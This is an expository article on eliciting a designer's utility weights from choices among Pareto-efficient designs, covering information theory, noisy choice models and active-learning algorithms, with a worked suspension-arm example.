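# How much choice feedback reveals about a designer's utility function

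## Design objectives, trade-offs and choices

An engineer designing a part has several objectives, and they usually conflict. A thicker bracket is stronger but heavier, and a better alloy lasts longer but costs more. Multi-objective optimization is the branch of applied mathematics that deals with such problems. Optimization software can search thousands of candidate designs and discard those that are clearly worse than others. Several designs usually remain, and which is best depends on how much the designer cares about, say, mass compared with cost. The common way to find out is to show her some designs and let her choose, which researchers call preference elicitation. Each choice gives the software a little evidence about what she values.

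### Objectives and the Pareto front

A *design objective* is a measured quantity by which people judge a design. In *Estimating Decision Uncertainty from Preference Uncertainty*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2026) work with ground vehicles. Two of the objectives are the area of wheel or track that touches the ground and the diameter of the tightest circle the vehicle can turn in. More contact area makes the vehicle steadier off the road, but it usually requires a longer frame, which widens the turning circle.

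Objectives come in different units, so it helps to rescale each one to run from 0 for the worst value under consideration to 1 for the best. A design's *outcome vector* is the list of its scores on all the objectives.

In a hypothetical example, an engineer is designing a suspension arm for a car. She has four objectives: low cost, low mass, strength, and durability (how many load cycles the arm survives before it cracks). The low-cost score runs from 0 at $60 to 1 at $20, so an arm that costs $36 scores 0.6. She has six candidate designs from a simulation.

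| Design | Low cost | Low mass | Strength | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| D | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| E | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| F | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

F can go at once. E is cheaper, lighter and stronger than F and just as durable, so nobody who wants these four things has a reason to build F. The general rule, in the form that Ceyhan (2026), in *ParetoChat*, gives it, is that a design with outcome vector $y$ is Pareto-efficient if no available design has an outcome vector $y'$ with

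$$y'_i \ge y_i \text{ for every objective } i, \quad \text{and} \quad y'_j > y_j \text{ for at least one } j.$$

The efficient designs, here A to E, make up the *Pareto front*. Moving from any one of them to another makes at least one objective worse.

Writing about aerospace work, Reverdy, Reddy and colleagues point out in *Integrating a human designer's preferences in Multidisciplinary Design Optimization* that every design on the Pareto front is the best one for some trade-off between the objectives, while an engineering project generally needs a single design. A person therefore has to supply the trade-off to select that design.

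With five designs she can look at them all. Real fronts are bigger, and the number of designs needed to cover one grows exponentially with the number of objectives. A front over four objectives is usually a three-dimensional surface, and covering it at ten steps in each direction takes about a thousand designs. With twelve objectives, the same coverage takes about a hundred billion. Each design may also take a lot of computation to evaluate. In *Multi-Objective Optimization of Next-Generation Aircraft Collision Avoidance Software*, Lepird (2015) needed some 20 minutes on 512 computing nodes to evaluate one version of the system he was tuning, so it was impractical to map the whole front before choosing from it.

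### Utility and the weighted sum

If the software had the designer's trade-offs in mathematical form, it could find the design she likes best directly. That form is a *utility function*, a rule that gives each outcome vector one number, higher for outcomes she prefers.

Reverdy and colleagues rely on a theorem of the economist Gérard Debreu to show that a designer has a utility function. For a finite list of designs, a utility function represents her preferences if they are complete (for any two designs she prefers one or is indifferent) and transitive (if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C). Over a continuous range of designs, the theorem also needs her preferences to be continuous, a condition that Reverdy and colleagues leave out. For example, a designer who would take any gain in strength, however tiny, over any saving in cost ranks all designs consistently, but no real-valued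 function reproduces her ranking. Few engineers have such preferences, so the omission matters little in practice.

The simplest utility function is the *weighted sum*. For a design with scores $y_1, \dots, y_m$ on $m$ objectives,

$$u(y) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i\, y_i, \qquad w_i \ge 0, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i = 1.$$

The *weights* $w_i$ express how much each objective counts. Let the true weights of the suspension-arm designer be 0.4 for low cost, 0.3 for low mass, 0.2 for strength and 0.1 for durability. Design E then has a utility of

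$$0.4 \times 0.6 + 0.3 \times 0.7 + 0.2 \times 0.6 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.62,$$

and the others come out at 0.61 (A), 0.59 (D), 0.57 (B), 0.56 (C) and 0.53 (F). The system does not know her weights. It knows only that there are four of them and that they add up to one, which leaves three unknown numbers.

Weights set the exchange rates between objectives. A designer with weights of 0.4 on cost and 0.1 on durability would give up 0.04 of durability score to gain 0.01 of cost score and feel no worse off. These rates depend on how each objective is scaled, which is one reason weights are so hard to state. Suppose someone adds a $100 arm to the candidates, so that costs run from $20 to $100 and saving a dollar moves the cost score half as far as before. To keep valuing a dollar as she did, the designer has to double the weight on cost relative to the rest. After the weights are rescaled to sum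 to one, her cost weight has risen from 0.4 to about 0.57, even though her preferences haven't changed.

The weighted sum also assumes that the exchange rates are the same everywhere. Reverdy and colleagues doubt that this holds beyond a small region: a designer with a target value for some objective will care about it a great deal while the design is far from the target and much less once it is close. Their own system keeps the sum but lets each objective contribute through a curve of its own,

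$$v(y) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} v_i(y_i),$$

where each $v_i$ never falls as the score rises. Even that is too narrow for some problems. Lin, Astudillo and colleagues (2022), in *Preference Exploration for Efficient Bayesian Optimization with Multiple Outcomes*, mention a material that should be neither too stiff nor too flexible, where more is better only up to a point.

Maximizing a weighted sum also generally recovers only some of the designs on the front, as Ceyhan notes. Suppose three designs on the front score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.45, 0.45) on two objectives. For any weights that sum to 1, one of the two extreme designs gets at least 0.5, while the middle one gets 0.45. A designer who picks the middle design, as plenty of people would, cannot have a weighted-sum utility, and a system that assumes she has one must treat her choice as a mistake.

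According to *Preference Elicitation for Step-Wise Explanations in Logic Puzzles* (2025), many solvers cannot handle non-linear utility functions, and psychological research on decision making lends the linear form some support. A linear function also reduces learning what somebody wants to estimating a few numbers, which makes it the natural place to start.

### One comparison and one pick

Suppose the system shows the designer A and B. A is cheap and light; B is tough. She prefers A, which has a utility of 0.61 against 0.57, though of course she does no such sum in her head. Her answer is a *pairwise comparison*. To use it, the system subtracts B's scores from A's, which gives +0.4 on cost, +0.1 on mass, −0.5 on strength and −0.5 on durability. If she answers by her weights, then

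$$0.4\,w_1 + 0.1\,w_2 > 0.5\,w_3 + 0.5\,w_4.$$

Because the weights add up to one, this simplifies to $9w_1 + 6w_2 > 5$. The system can rule out every set of weights that fails this test. Equal weights fail, because a designer who cared equally about all four objectives would have chosen B, by 0.65 to 0.525. Geometrically, the answer divides the space of possible weights with a plane and rules out one side. If both answers were equally likely beforehand, the system has gained one *bit* of information.

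Now suppose the system puts all five designs on the front before her and she picks E. This is a *Pareto pick*, and it contains four comparisons, since E has beaten each of the others:

- E over B gives $w_1 + w_2 > 0.6$, so cost and mass together carry more than 60% of the weight.
- E over A gives $4w_1 + w_2 < 2$, so cost alone carries less than half.
- E over C gives $4w_2 + 3w_3 > 3w_1$, which rules out a designer who cares about cost and durability and little else.
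- E over D gives $w_1 + w_3 + 3w_4 > 2w_2$, which keeps mass from taking nearly everything.

The system has never asked for a weight, and it already has a fair outline of this designer.

But the outline is wrong if the engineer picks the wrong design. E beat A by only 0.01, a difference that a tired engineer could easily miss. If she had picked A, the system would have concluded that $4w_1 + w_2 > 2$ and ruled out her true weights, which give 1.9. Most practical methods therefore treat an answer as evidence that can be wrong.

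### Why designers choose instead of stating weights

The designer often cannot state her four weights, although asking for them would be quicker. Liu and colleagues observe that decision makers rarely state weights precisely, and that the preferences they do express are noisy, vary with context and develop as they come to understand the trade-offs. Ceyhan, who works at the food-delivery company Just Eat Takeaway, describes managers who speak in qualitative terms, while the optimization systems require exact parameters.

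A rough guess at the weights is not good enough either. Liu and colleagues show that when the objectives are linear in a design variable, the best value of that variable is at one end of its range, and a small change in the weights can move it to the other end.

In his thesis, Lepird tuned ACAS X, software that warns pilots of other aircraft and tells them to climb or descend. It has to prevent near collisions without raising so many alerts that it becomes useless. Collisions matter more than alerts, and in a small test he began with naive weights of 0.990 for the rate of near collisions and 0.010 for the rate of alerts. After 50 rounds of optimization, an expert compared pairs of the resulting designs. Lepird fitted new weights to the expert's answers and got 0.508 for near collisions and 0.492 for alerts.

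Lepird's weights measure the importance of reaching a target rate for alerts and for collisions, so an even split does not mean that the expert thought an alert as bad as a collision. The weights depend on the targets, just as the weight on cost depended on the price range. Still, nobody would have arrived at an even split by introspection. The naive weights had made the optimizer favor safety too heavily over reducing alerts.

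Lepird then repeated the exercise on the full system, using twelve measures. Experts from the US Federal Aviation Administration, its European counterparts, potential vendors and pilots' associations gave their preferences by comparing five designs. The weight on one measure rose from 0.05 to 0.232, and the weight on another fell from 0.17 to 0.037. Performance then improved on the measures the experts had wanted improved. Lepird warns that the second stage of optimization would probably have made gains anyway, because it started where the first had stopped. He was unable to do a control run.

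Choosing between options also takes people little time and effort. *Preference Elicitation for Step-Wise Explanations in Logic Puzzles* describes pairwise comparison as the most common kind of query because it requires less mental effort. Lin and colleagues ran five pilots in which data scientists and machine-learning engineers at Meta compared outcome vectors with four to nine entries. Average response times ranged from 7.8 to 12.7 seconds per comparison, so 75 comparisons would take about 10 to 16 minutes. About one answer in ten was an error.

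### Inferring preferences from choices

Economists were the first to study what choices reveal about utility. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed to build the theory of the consumer on what people buy, hoping to free it "from any vestigial traces of the utility concept", as quoted in Alan Isaac's lecture notes. His approach nevertheless led to a test of whether a person's purchases could have come from maximizing a utility function. *New developments in revealed preference theory* (2019) traces this work from Samuelson to Hal Varian in 1982. The central result is Afriat's theorem of 1967. *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024) states it as follows: purchases fit some continuous and increasing utility function if and only if they contain no cycle of revealed preferences in which at least one preference is strict. A shopper whose purchases put A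 above B, B above C and C above A fails this test.

Marketing researchers wanted to measure the trade-offs people make. Marketers' favorite method for this is conjoint analysis, according to Green, Krieger and Wind's *Thirty Years of Conjoint Analysis* (2001). People respond to descriptions of hypothetical products, and the analyst estimates how much each attribute is worth to them. Operations researchers brought the idea to optimization. In 1976 Zionts and Wallenius inferred weights from pairwise judgments, and in 1983 Steuer and Choo narrowed down the possible weights according to which design a person picked from a sample of the front. AI researchers took up the idea around 2000, when Urszula Chajewska and colleagues treated a patient's utilities in prenatal counseling as uncertain quantities to be updated after each answer. Soon afterwards, Craig Boutilier tried to plan whole sequences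 of questions in advance, but his program needed more than seven hours of computation for a choice among seven items.

Nearly all of this work assumes that a system should learn what its user wants. Some AI safety researchers would rather build powerful systems that know a technical field thoroughly but know very little about people. Such a system could design suspension arms up to the Pareto front, where somebody has to choose among the designs. If the designer chooses, the system receives evidence about a person. That evidence can be sensitive, although four weights for a suspension arm look harmless. Lepird withheld the names of his twelve measures because publishing them with their weights would have exposed his sponsor's priorities to public judgment. It therefore matters how much one answer reveals, how many answers are needed to determine the trade-offs, and what stays hidden however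 many answers the designer gives. It also matters whether the resulting weights amount to a model of a person or only describe trade-offs between properties of car parts.

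## How much information one answer carries

When the suspension-arm designer preferred A to B, the system could discard some of the weights she might have had. The larger the share it discarded, the more information her answer carried. Information theory provides a unit for this amount and a way to calculate it.

### Entropy and mutual information

Learning that an event of probability $p$ has happened gives $\log_2(1/p)$ bits of information. That is one bit if the event had an even chance, two bits if it had one chance in four, and nothing if it was certain. The *entropy* of an uncertain quantity $X$ is the average of this over its possible values:

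$$H(X) = \sum_x p(x)\,\log_2 \frac{1}{p(x)}.$$

When a question has two possible answers, the entropy of the answer, usually written $h(p)$, depends only on the probability $p$ of one of them. It is 1 bit at $p = 0.5$, 0.47 bits at $p = 0.1$, and zero when the answer is certain. With $n$ possible answers, entropy is at most $\log_2 n$ bits, which it reaches only if all $n$ are equally likely.

The *mutual information* $I(r; w)$ between a designer's answer $r$ and her weights $w$ is the average amount by which learning the answer reduces the uncertainty about the weights. It equals the entropy of $w$ before she answers minus its average entropy afterwards. Mutual information is symmetric, so knowing her weights would reduce the uncertainty about her answer by the same average amount. An answer can therefore never carry more information than its own entropy.

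A comparison between two designs has two possible answers, so it carries at most one bit. A pick among $n$ designs carries at most $\log_2 n$ bits, which is 2.32 for five designs, 6.6 for a hundred and about 10 for a thousand. Doubling the number of designs raises this limit by one bit but also doubles the number the engineer has to look at. The maximum per design viewed is 0.5 bits for a comparison, 0.46 for a pick among five and 0.07 for a pick among a hundred.

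The ceilings apply to the average over possible answers, and a single answer can exceed them. Suppose the system starts with a *uniform prior*, meaning that it treats every set of four weights as equally likely. Only about 25% of those sets favor A over B, so the designer's choice of A gave the system two bits. Choosing B would have given it 0.4 bits, and the expected information before she answered was 0.82 bits. Her pick of E from all five designs gave the system four bits, because E is best for only about 6% of the possible weights. B is best for about 60% of them and would have given it 0.7 bits.

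These figures depend on the prior, and what a uniform prior means depends on the scales. If adding the $100 arm stretches the cost scale, treating all weights as equally likely implies a different belief about how much the designer minds spending a dollar.

To decide what to ask, a system can use the symmetry and write the worth of a question as

$$I(r; w) = H(r) - \mathbb{E}_w\big[H(r \mid w)\big].$$

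$H(r)$ is the system's uncertainty about what she will answer. $H(r \mid w)$ is the uncertainty that would remain if her weights were known exactly, and it comes from her wavering and mistakes. The formula averages $H(r \mid w)$ over all the weights that are still possible. For a designer who never errs, this term is zero, so the information in her answer equals $H(r)$.

Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, explain that this form is more practical because the direct definition requires the entropy of a long list of unknown numbers, which is hard to compute. The system would also have to update its beliefs for every candidate question and every possible reply. The rearranged formula needs only entropies of the answer, which has two possible values. It favors questions for which the remaining possibilities each give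 a confident prediction but the predictions disagree, so Houlsby and colleagues named the method Bayesian active learning by disagreement. *Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization with Active Preference Learning* (2023) applies the method to a designer's weights, and Dubey, De Peuter and colleagues (2026), in *Active Preference Learning over Latent Preference Archetypes for Many-Objective Bayesian Optimization*, use it for problems with four or more objectives.

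### The weights behind a pick

With two objectives, the only unknown is the weight $w$ on the first, because the second gets $1 - w$. Here is a front of five designs for that case.

| Design | Utility | Best when $w$ is |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | $1 - w$ | below 0.2 |
| (0.4, 0.9) | $0.9 - 0.5w$ | 0.2 to 0.4 |
| (0.7, 0.7) | $0.7$ | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| (0.9, 0.4) | $0.4 + 0.5w$ | 0.6 to 0.8 |
| (1, 0) | $w$ | above 0.8 |

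If the designer picks (0.7, 0.7) and her choice follows her weights, $w$ lies between 0.4 and 0.6. Under a uniform prior, each design had a one in five chance of being picked, so the pick carries $\log_2 5 = 2.32$ bits and shrinks the range of possible weights to a fifth of its length.

Only two of the four comparisons in this pick help determine $w$. She preferred her pick to (0.4, 0.9), so the system can conclude that $w$ is above 0.4. She also preferred it to (0.9, 0.4), so $w$ must be below 0.6. Her preference for it over the two extreme designs only puts $w$ between 0.3 and 0.7, which the first two comparisons already imply.

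Few fronts divide the weights so evenly. If the front consists of (0, 1), (0.9, 0.9) and (1, 0), the middle design is best for every $w$ from 0.1 to 0.9. If all weights are equally likely, a designer has an 80% chance of picking it, and that pick gives the system only 0.32 bits. The average over the three possible picks, weighted by their probabilities, is 0.92 bits, compared with a maximum of 1.58 for three options. Prior knowledge can also make a pick less informative. If the system already gives the middle of the five designs a 70% chance of being picked, the designer's picking it adds only 0.5 bits.

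With any number of objectives, a designer who picks $y$ and answers by her weights must have weights in the set

$$C(y) = \{\, w \ge 0 : \; w \cdot (y - y') \ge 0 \ \text{ for every other available } y' \,\}.$$

Each rejected design $y'$ adds one inequality, whose boundary is a plane through the origin in the space of weights. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number keeps them on the same side of every such plane, so $C(y)$ is a *cone*, a set of rays from the origin. Because the weights must sum to one, only a slice of the cone is allowed. With two objectives, the slice is an interval of values for one weight, such as 0.4 to 0.6. With three, it is a polygon inside a triangle, and with the suspension arm's four, it is a solid with flat faces inside a tetrahedron. Under a uniform prior, the information in a pick is $\log_2(1/p)$, where $p$ is the slice's share of all allowed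 weights.

*Folklore in Multi-Objective Optimisation* (Bachtler, 2026) collects proofs of results that specialists have long used without a proper reference, including several about these slices. For any finite set of designs, the slices together cover all weights, and any two that touch share a face. Each slice is convex, so if designers with $w = 0.42$ and $w = 0.58$ would both pick the same design, everyone with a weight in between would pick it too.

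One of his results concerns designs that lie exactly on the line between two others. Suppose the front also includes (0.55, 0.8), halfway between (0.4, 0.9) and (0.7, 0.7). Its slice is the overlap of theirs, the single value $w = 0.4$, where all three designs tie. Taken literally, a pick of this design would fix the weight exactly. A sensible system would instead treat the pick as a sign that the designer may have found the three designs hard to tell apart.

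### Picks from a dent in the front

If that design is replaced with (0.55, 0.75), the new design is still on the front, since each of the others is worse on one of the two objectives. Its utility is $0.75 - 0.2w$, which exceeds that of (0.7, 0.7) only if $w$ is below 0.25 and that of (0.4, 0.9) only if $w$ is above 0.5. No weight satisfies both conditions, so the cone is empty. Ceyhan calls a design on the front *supported* if some weighted sum makes it the best and *unsupported* if none does. Unsupported designs lie where the front bends inward.

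If a system assumes that a designer maximizes a weighted sum and never makes mistakes, it gives zero probability to her picking a design from a dent in the front. When she does pick one, the system must either allow for mistakes or give up the weighted sum. Dubey and colleagues give up the weighted sum and use a Chebyshev utility, which rates a design only by the objective with the most extreme weighted score. Optimizers use functions of this family because they can reach every design on a front, including those in dents.

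Dents in Pareto fronts do occur in practice. Topology optimization is a method in which software computes where in a given space to put material and where to leave holes. In *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization*, De Weer, Sigmund and Eichfelder (2026) traced fronts for pairs of objectives such as volume, maximum stress and how much a structure deforms under load. They found fronts pieced together from several local ones, with dents and sometimes gaps, whereas the literature often reports smooth fronts that bulge outward.

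According to De Weer and colleagues, most published fronts in the field come from one of two methods, one of which is to optimize a weighted sum repeatedly with different weights. A front made that way omits the designs that would contradict a weighted sum, so any single design an engineer chooses from it will be consistent with some weighted sum, even if her preferences are not.

### Wrong answers

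In the simplest model of mistakes, the designer gives the wrong answer with a fixed probability $q$, however easy or hard the question. Even if the system knew her weights, the entropy of her answer would then be $h(q)$. Since $H(r)$ is at most one bit, a comparison carries at most

$$1 - h(q) \ \text{bits.}$$

One answer to a choice between two options carries at most 0.53 bits at an error rate of 10%, 0.28 at 20% and 0.19 at 25%. It therefore takes at least two answers at 10%, four at 20% or six at 25% to gain the one bit that a single reliable answer could provide.

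An error rate of 10% removes nearly half the information because there is no way to tell which answers are wrong. If two kinds of designer are equally likely at first, one who prefers A and one who prefers B, the answer "A" raises the probability of the first kind to 90%. If the designer then answers "B" to the same question, the probability returns to 50%, so the two answers together give no information about which kind she is.

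Errors reduce the information in a pick in the same way. If a designer picks wrongly from the five-design front 10% of the time, and her mistakes fall evenly on the other four designs, each pick carries 1.65 bits instead of 2.32.

Lin and colleagues gave their simulated designers a constant error rate of 10%. A constant rate is crude, though, because a designer is more likely to confuse two designs she likes almost equally than to take one she finds much worse. A *random utility model* builds this in. It adds a random disturbance to the utility of each design and supposes that she chooses whichever total is higher. Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries*, write the general form as

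$$P(\text{A over B}) = F\big(u(A) - u(B)\big),$$

where $F$ rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half at zero. Two choices of $F$ account for most applications. The logistic or Bradley-Terry model has

$$P(\text{A over B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,(u(A) - u(B))}},$$

where $\beta$ measures how reliable she is. The probit or Thurstone-Mosteller model uses the cumulative bell curve instead. The two differ little in shape, and in both the chance of a wrong answer approaches one half as the utilities approach each other. For a pick among several designs, the logistic model makes the probability of each design proportional to $e^{\beta u}$. When Lin and colleagues replaced the constant error rate with a probit one, their results were similar.

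Her answer carries very little information when the pair is nearly tied. If she is right 60% of the time, it carries 0.03 bits. At 55% it carries 0.007, so the system would need about 140 such answers to gain one bit. Ge and colleagues prove a related worst-case result: the number of comparisons the system needs to predict her preferences can grow exponentially as the required accuracy rises. This applies when the system has no say in which pairs she compares and her errors follow any of the standard random utility models. Their proof uses a single nearly tied pair, repeated many times. They also show that a system can learn to predict her efficiently under assumptions that limit the share of near-ties.

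### Even splits and near-ties

For a designer who never errs, the best comparison splits the possible weights in half. With realistic errors, that rule can pick a very poor comparison. For example, suppose a designer's answers follow the logistic model with $\beta = 20$, so she is right nine times in ten when two utilities differ by 0.11. The system has a uniform prior over $w$ and can ask about designs from the five-design front or small variations on them.

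| Comparison | Preference flips at $w$ = | Bits if she never errs | Wrong answers | Bits with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) or (1, 0) | 0.5 | 1 | 3% | 0.88 |
| (0.4, 0.9) or (0.9, 0.4) | 0.5 | 1 | 7% | 0.76 |
| (0, 1) or (0.7, 0.7) | 0.3 | 0.88 | 7% | 0.65 |
| (0.69, 0.71) or (0.71, 0.69) | 0.5 | 1 | 45% | 0.01 |

The last pair splits the weights exactly in half, but its answer carries almost no information because the two designs are so alike that no plausible designer would care much which she gets. Comparing (0, 1) with (0.7, 0.7) splits the weights 30 to 70 and gives about 65 times as much information. A pair in which one design is better on everything also gives almost no information, because the system can predict the answer.

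Near-ties also become harder to avoid as the system learns. Suppose earlier answers have narrowed $w$ to between 0.45 and 0.55. No pair of designs separates the weights in that range more strongly than (0, 1) and (1, 0), but the utilities of those two designs now differ by at most 0.1. Comparing them gave 0.88 bits at the start and now gives 0.19. Under a random utility model, each further halving of the range therefore takes more answers than the one before, whereas with a constant error rate it would take the same number.

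*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) studies this problem in robots that learn a person's preferences by showing two movements and asking which is better. In its opening example, a household robot needs to know how fast to reach for a plate, from 0 to 10 meters per second. Asking whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1 would halve the range, but people can't tell those speeds apart.

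Volume removal, the method they criticize, chooses the question expected to eliminate the largest share of the possible weights. They prove that a question with two identical options achieves this maximum, because each answer has a probability of one half whatever the person wants, and volume removal scores an even split highest regardless of its cause. They argue that the method has worked in practice only because the search for the maximum tends to get stuck at lower-scoring questions, which are more informative. Houlsby and colleagues had described a similar failure in classification, where a rule that maximizes $H(r)$ alone keeps selecting cases near the boundary or with noisy answers.

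Subtracting the average of $H(r \mid w)$ removes the problem. For two identical options, $H(r)$ and $H(r \mid w)$ are both one bit, so the answer carries no information. Bıyık and colleagues contrast this with a question that half of the possible people would certainly answer one way and the other half would certainly answer the other way. There $H(r)$ is again one bit but $H(r \mid w)$ is zero, so the answer carries one bit. This question is also easy to answer. The formula favors easy questions without a separate term for ease, because hard questions produce unreliable answers.

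They compared the two methods on four simulated tasks, including driving and tossing objects into baskets, with 100 randomly drawn sets of weights. On all four, choosing questions by mutual information led to faster learning and fewer wrong answers, especially among the early questions. They then asked people 30 questions, half from each method in random order. Fifteen people answered for the driving and tossing tasks, and 12 for a real robot arm. In all three settings, people rated the mutual-information questions as easier to answer. On driving and tossing, they were also less likely to say that they couldn't tell the options apart, and they preferred the behavior the robot learned from those questions. The groups were small, but the people didn't know which method had produced each question, and their answers, unlike simulated ones, didn't have to follow the logistic model.

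A system can also let people decline to choose. Bıyık and colleagues tested an "About Equal" button, which they assumed people press when the difference in utility is too small to notice. With three possible answers, the maximum information per answer rises to 1.58 bits. Near-ties also become informative, because pressing the button indicates that the person's weights are close to the point where her preference flips. Simulated users with the button made fewer wrong choices, and the system learned faster.

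These results assume the random utility model, which may be wrong about which comparisons people find hard. Under the model, (0, 1) against (1, 0) is the easiest comparison in the table, but an engineer might find it harder to choose between two extreme designs she would never build than between two that differ mainly in weight. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is only as good as its model of human choice. They also tried a penalty that steers the system toward questions in which one feature differs much more than the rest, because people may find these easier to interpret.

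The system doesn't know $\beta$ in advance either, and Bıyık and colleagues show how to estimate this noise level from the answers too. Each comparison then gives at most one bit in total about the weights and how careful the designer is. Dubey and colleagues also allow a designer to have several sets of weights, such as one for when cost is pressing and another for when safety is. Some of the information in each answer then goes toward identifying which set she is using, which leaves less for learning the weights themselves.

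## Learning the weights with questions the system chooses

One yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, so the number of answers a system needs depends on how many bits it takes to write down the designer's weights. This section assumes that her utility is a weighted sum and that the system chooses each question after seeing the earlier answers. Choosing questions this way is called *active learning*. In *passive learning*, the system does not choose which pairs she compares.

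### The fewest answers that could be enough

Suppose the system wants the four suspension-arm weights to the nearest 0.05. The weights add up to one, so there are 1,771 possible combinations, one for each way of dividing twenty units of 0.05 among four objectives. If all are equally likely, identifying one takes $\log_2 1771 = 10.8$ bits. The system therefore needs at least 11 error-free answers, whatever questions it asks. Ten answers can form only 1,024 different sequences, too few to give each combination its own.

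| Objectives | Step | Combinations | Bits | Fewest answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.05 | 1,771 | 10.8 | 11 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 176,851 | 17.4 | 18 |
| 6 | 0.05 | 53,130 | 15.7 | 16 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 10,015,005 | 23.3 | 24 |

By this count, making the steps five times finer multiplies the combinations by a hundred but requires only seven more answers. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) show that, in general, a system needs at least on the order of $d \log(1/\varepsilon)$ comparisons to get within a distance $\varepsilon$ of $d$ weights.

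If the weights are multiples of 0.05, 11 answers are also enough. The quantity $441w_1 + 21w_2 + w_3$ takes a different value for each of the 1,771 combinations, so the system can sort them by it. It can then ask whether the designer's value lies above or below the middle of the list, discard half, and repeat. Every such question can be asked as a choice between two designs. Because the weights sum to 1, asking whether $a \cdot w$ exceeds $t$, where $a$ is the vector of coefficients, is the same as comparing two designs whose scores differ by $a_i - t$ on each objective $i$, scaled down to fit the scoring range. But the last few answers would depend on utility differences of less than 0.001, which no engineer could judge.

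### Halving one weight at a time

The active algorithm of Ge and colleagues chooses more sensible questions. It tracks the set of weights that are still possible and works through the objectives in order. For each one, it finds the range of values the weight could still take, chooses a question that splits this range in half, and discards the half that the answer rules out. It repeats this until the range is narrow enough, then moves to the next objective. The last weight needs no questions because the other weights determine it.

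To ask whether the first weight exceeds some value $c$, the system shows two designs. The first is ahead by $1 - c$ on the first objective, and the second is ahead by $c$ on each of the others. The first has the higher utility if

$$(1-c)\,w_1 > c\,(w_2 + w_3 + w_4) = c\,(1 - w_1),$$

which simplifies to $w_1 > c$. With $c = 0.5$, one arm costs $20 less, and the other is better by half the scale on mass, strength and durability. The suspension-arm designer, whose true cost weight is 0.4, takes the second arm. Her next answers narrow the weight as follows.

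| Is the cost weight above | Answer | Range left |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5? | no | 0 to 0.5 |
| 0.25? | yes | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| 0.375? | yes | 0.375 to 0.5 |
| 0.4375? | no | 0.375 to 0.4375 |
| 0.40625? | no | 0.375 to 0.40625 |

Five halvings leave a range of 1/32, or about 0.03. Five more questions on mass and five on strength bring the total to 15. The system takes the middle of each range and estimates her weights at 0.39, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.11. The true values are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1.

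Fifteen questions is more than the minimum of 11, partly because the answers determine the weights more finely than steps of 0.05. The minimum at that finer resolution is 13. The other two answers rule out combinations that cannot occur, such as cost and mass weights both above 0.5. The algorithm avoids some of this waste by calculating each weight's range from the combinations still possible. Once the cost weight is known to be at least 0.375, for example, the mass weight can't exceed 0.625. This way, 14 questions are enough for this designer.

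Halving a weight's range can also yield less than one bit of information. If all sets of four weights are equally likely, only one in eight gives cost more than half the total, so the first answer gives 0.54 bits on average. Asking whether the weight exceeds 0.21 would split the possibilities evenly and give about one bit. Ge and colleagues cut the range in the middle because their guarantee has to hold for unlikely designers too.

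Their bound says that, without errors, the algorithm gets within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the true weights after a number of answers of order

$$m \log\frac{\sqrt{m}}{\varepsilon}$$

for $m$ objectives. The proof traps the $m - 1$ unknown weights in a box with sides of $2\varepsilon/\sqrt{m-1}$. The center of such a box is at most $\varepsilon$ from any point in it, and shrinking each side to that length takes about $\log_2(\sqrt{m-1}/2\varepsilon)$ halvings. The cuts need not be exact. If the software can only produce designs that cut within a tenth of the range from its middle, each answer still removes at least two fifths of it. Compared with the lower bound that Zilberstein and colleagues give, the algorithm is off by little more than the $\sqrt{m}$ inside the logarithm.

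Marketing researchers had been cutting down sets of weights in this way for two decades. Wei, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility*, describe the standard *polyhedral method*, which chooses each question so that its plane passes through a central point of the set and roughly halves it. Nobody had proved that the set shrinks to a point with this method. Successive cuts can be nearly parallel, leaving a long, thin set with a small volume but a large diameter. Wei and colleagues instead make several cuts at right angles to each other through the center of the smallest ball that contains the set. They prove that each round of these cuts shrinks the set's diameter by at least a constant factor.

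One cut isn't enough to shrink the ball, because the smallest ball that contains half of it is the same size. Three perpendicular cuts leave an eighth of the ball, which fits in a ball with 0.82 times the radius. With four objectives, halving the radius therefore takes about ten answers in the worst case, whereas the box of Ge and colleagues halves in three. In their experiments, though, Wei and colleagues found convergence comparable to the older method's.

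All these algorithms invent the designs they ask about. An engineer can compare two arms that nobody could build, but she may find it odd, and her answers may be less reliable. If the system can only show existing designs, it has far fewer questions to choose from. The five arms on the front make only ten pairs. Cohen-Addad, d'Orsi and colleagues study this restriction in *Combinatorial Optimization using Comparison Oracles* (2025), aiming to find the best option instead of the weights. They note that in some problems a small change in the weights alters none of the answers, so comparisons cannot recover the weights at all.

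### What the system loses when it cannot choose

If the system receives pairs at random, most answers give it no new information. If each pair tests a single weight against a random value between 0 and 1, the range still possible after $n$ answers is on average about $2/n$ wide, because only the nearest tested value on each side of the weight matters. Narrowing the range to 1/32 takes about 64 random questions, or five if the system chooses each question to halve it.

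Ge and colleagues distinguish between predicting the designer's answers about further pairs like those already seen and learning her weights. A system can learn to predict her answers without choosing its questions. If she makes no errors, it needs on the order of $(m + \log(1/\delta))/\varepsilon$ answers, where $\varepsilon$ is now the share of wrong predictions and $\delta$ the chance that the learning fails. Cutting wrong predictions from 10% to 1% therefore takes ten times as many answers, but a system that chooses its questions needs only three or four more answers per weight.

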